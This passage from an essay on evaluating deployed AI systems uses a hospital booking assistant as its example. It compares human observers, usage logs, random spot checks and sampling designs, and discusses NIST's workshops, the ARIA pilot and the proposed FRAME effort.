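### Combining observation and logs

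Observers can go first, to learn what the software should record. After they discover Fault B, the hospital could ask each patient to tap the building she will go to as part of the confirmation. The log would then record wrong answers, so the hospital could count mistakes in all 100,000 monthly sessions, including those at home.

The step would have to be compulsory. Workshop participants warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy. Having to choose a building may also make patients read the confirmation more carefully. That would be welcome, but the new figure would then not show how common the mistake was before.

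The observers and the log readers also need the same definition of a mistake. In its ARIA pilot, NIST worked out only after testing which annotator questions and user questions measured the same thing. It now plans to match the questions as it writes them.

A second design uses random checks to estimate what the logs miss. The hospital's automated reviewer flags 1,008 sessions a month and passes the other 98,992 as clean. Staff could pick 500 of the clean sessions at random and, in the hall or by telephone the same day, ask each patient where and when the appointment is. If ten patients answered wrongly, the hospital could estimate that its logs miss about 2,000 mistaken patients a month. Telephone calls would also reach people who booked from home.

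Dubois and colleagues advise oversampling rare but important categories, which makes such checks more efficient. Suppose that in 10 percent of the clean sessions a patient is moved to a different site, and that 16 percent of those patients misunderstand the change. Among all other patients, the rate of misunderstanding is 0.44 percent. The table compares two ways of choosing 500 patients.

| | 500 drawn from all sessions | 250 from each group |
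|---|---|---|
| Mistaken patients to expect | 10 | 41 |
| Uncorrected rate | 2% | 8.2% |
| Rate after weighting each group by its true size | 2% | 2% |
| Typical error of the estimate | 0.63 percentage points | 0.44 percentage points |

If the hospital sampled 250 patients from each group, it would have four times as many mistakes to learn from and a more precise estimate of the overall rate. But it would have to weight each group's rate by that group's share of patients (0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 0.44% = 2%), because the unweighted rate would be four times too high.

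Dubois and colleagues labelled a quarter of their transcripts to test their reviewer, but they list the right sample size as an open question. A quarter of the hospital's sessions would be 25,000 a month. The rule of three gives a more practical minimum. To show that a fault affects no more than one session in 1,000, the hospital needs to check at least 3,000 random sessions and find no instance of it.

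In a third design, software identifies where a person should look. Suppose the log shows that receptionists at one site reject 30 percent of the assistant's proposals, compared with 5 percent elsewhere. An observer could spend a few days there and a few at an ordinary site for comparison. She should ask about particular rejections on the same day, while the receptionists still remember their reasons. Disagreements between methods are another good place to start. If a keyword search flags a session but a language model does not, Dubois and colleagues recommend that a person review it.

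This third design is the cheapest, but it finds only problems that leave a trace in the log, so the hospital would still need some random checks. It should also decide in advance who will act on an alarm, since workshop participants said it was often unclear what the plan was after monitoring detected something odd.

### Guidance and pilots so far

Rao and colleagues' report comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held the three workshops in 2025. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part, and the team also reviewed 87 papers. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring AI systems after release, including how to run field studies. Questions about how people interact with AI systems made up a larger share of participants' comments than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected them.

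NIST's ARIA pilot tried part of a combined design in a test rather than in real use. Schwartz and Waters propose a larger effort, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. FRAME plans to have thousands of people carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. Software will record whether they use or ignore the AI, how many steps they take and whether they go back to their old way of working. Participants will describe where they became confused, worked around a failure or gave up.

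FRAME will also run scripted chatbot sessions on the same tasks. People and a language model will then sort the scripted and real sessions using the same criteria. Comparing the scripted sessions with the real ones should show how much depends on the users, and comparing the people's sorting with the model's should show what an automated reviewer misses. A transport company, for example, could find out which steps in planning routes and notifying customers still need a dispatcher.

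FRAME was still building this system when the white paper appeared in March 2026. Schwartz and Waters call the participants observers, but the participants will take part remotely and annotate their own sessions, and stand-in tasks will replace the riskiest ones. In the terms used here, the plan combines logs with reports. It should reveal many of the workarounds that usage data miss, but not mistakes that participants fail to notice, such as wrongly believing that the AI is saving them time.

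Cost is a recurring obstacle. Participants told Rao and colleagues that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, and more so if it requires a person, but their comments didn't include prices. A hospital budgeting for a combined design would do best to run a small trial and record how many hours it takes to find each confirmed fault.

### Will better instruments replace observers?

Cameras, screen recordings and location data already capture much of what once required a human observer. Schwartz and Waters themselves note that large-scale smartphone data revealed patterns that individual user studies had missed, including links between heavy use and sleep. The hospital may not need observers to count Fault B either. If the check-in desks record where each patient arrives, a program can compare that location with the booking.

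The objection is largely right about problems that leave a trace somewhere. The reply that somebody first has to think of comparing the two sets of records was stronger when computers could search only for what people had specified. A capable language model with access to both sets might notice the mismatch without being asked.

But someone has to check the instruments. Suppose the hospital installs a camera system meant to recognise confused patients. To find out whether it works, staff have to ask patients what they understood. They also have to repeat the check after each update to the assistant, because a new version can mislead people in new ways. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that the correct answers needed for such checks are often delayed, costly or unavailable once a system is in use.

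To replace an observer completely, instruments would have to record nearly everything the observer could see and hear, including a patient's conversation with her husband. The hospital or its supplier would normally own those recordings and decide who could study them. A researcher with a clipboard who asks one question and writes down no names is less intrusive, and can work for someone independent.

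Kirgis and colleagues argue that no evaluation of AI agents is credible without log analysis, but even they do not claim that logs are sufficient. As instruments improve, observers will probably make shorter visits and spend a larger share of their time checking the instruments. For the hospital, a reasonable minimum would be to observe about 150 randomly chosen sessions after each major update. This would take four days and give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of any visible fault that affects one patient in 50.
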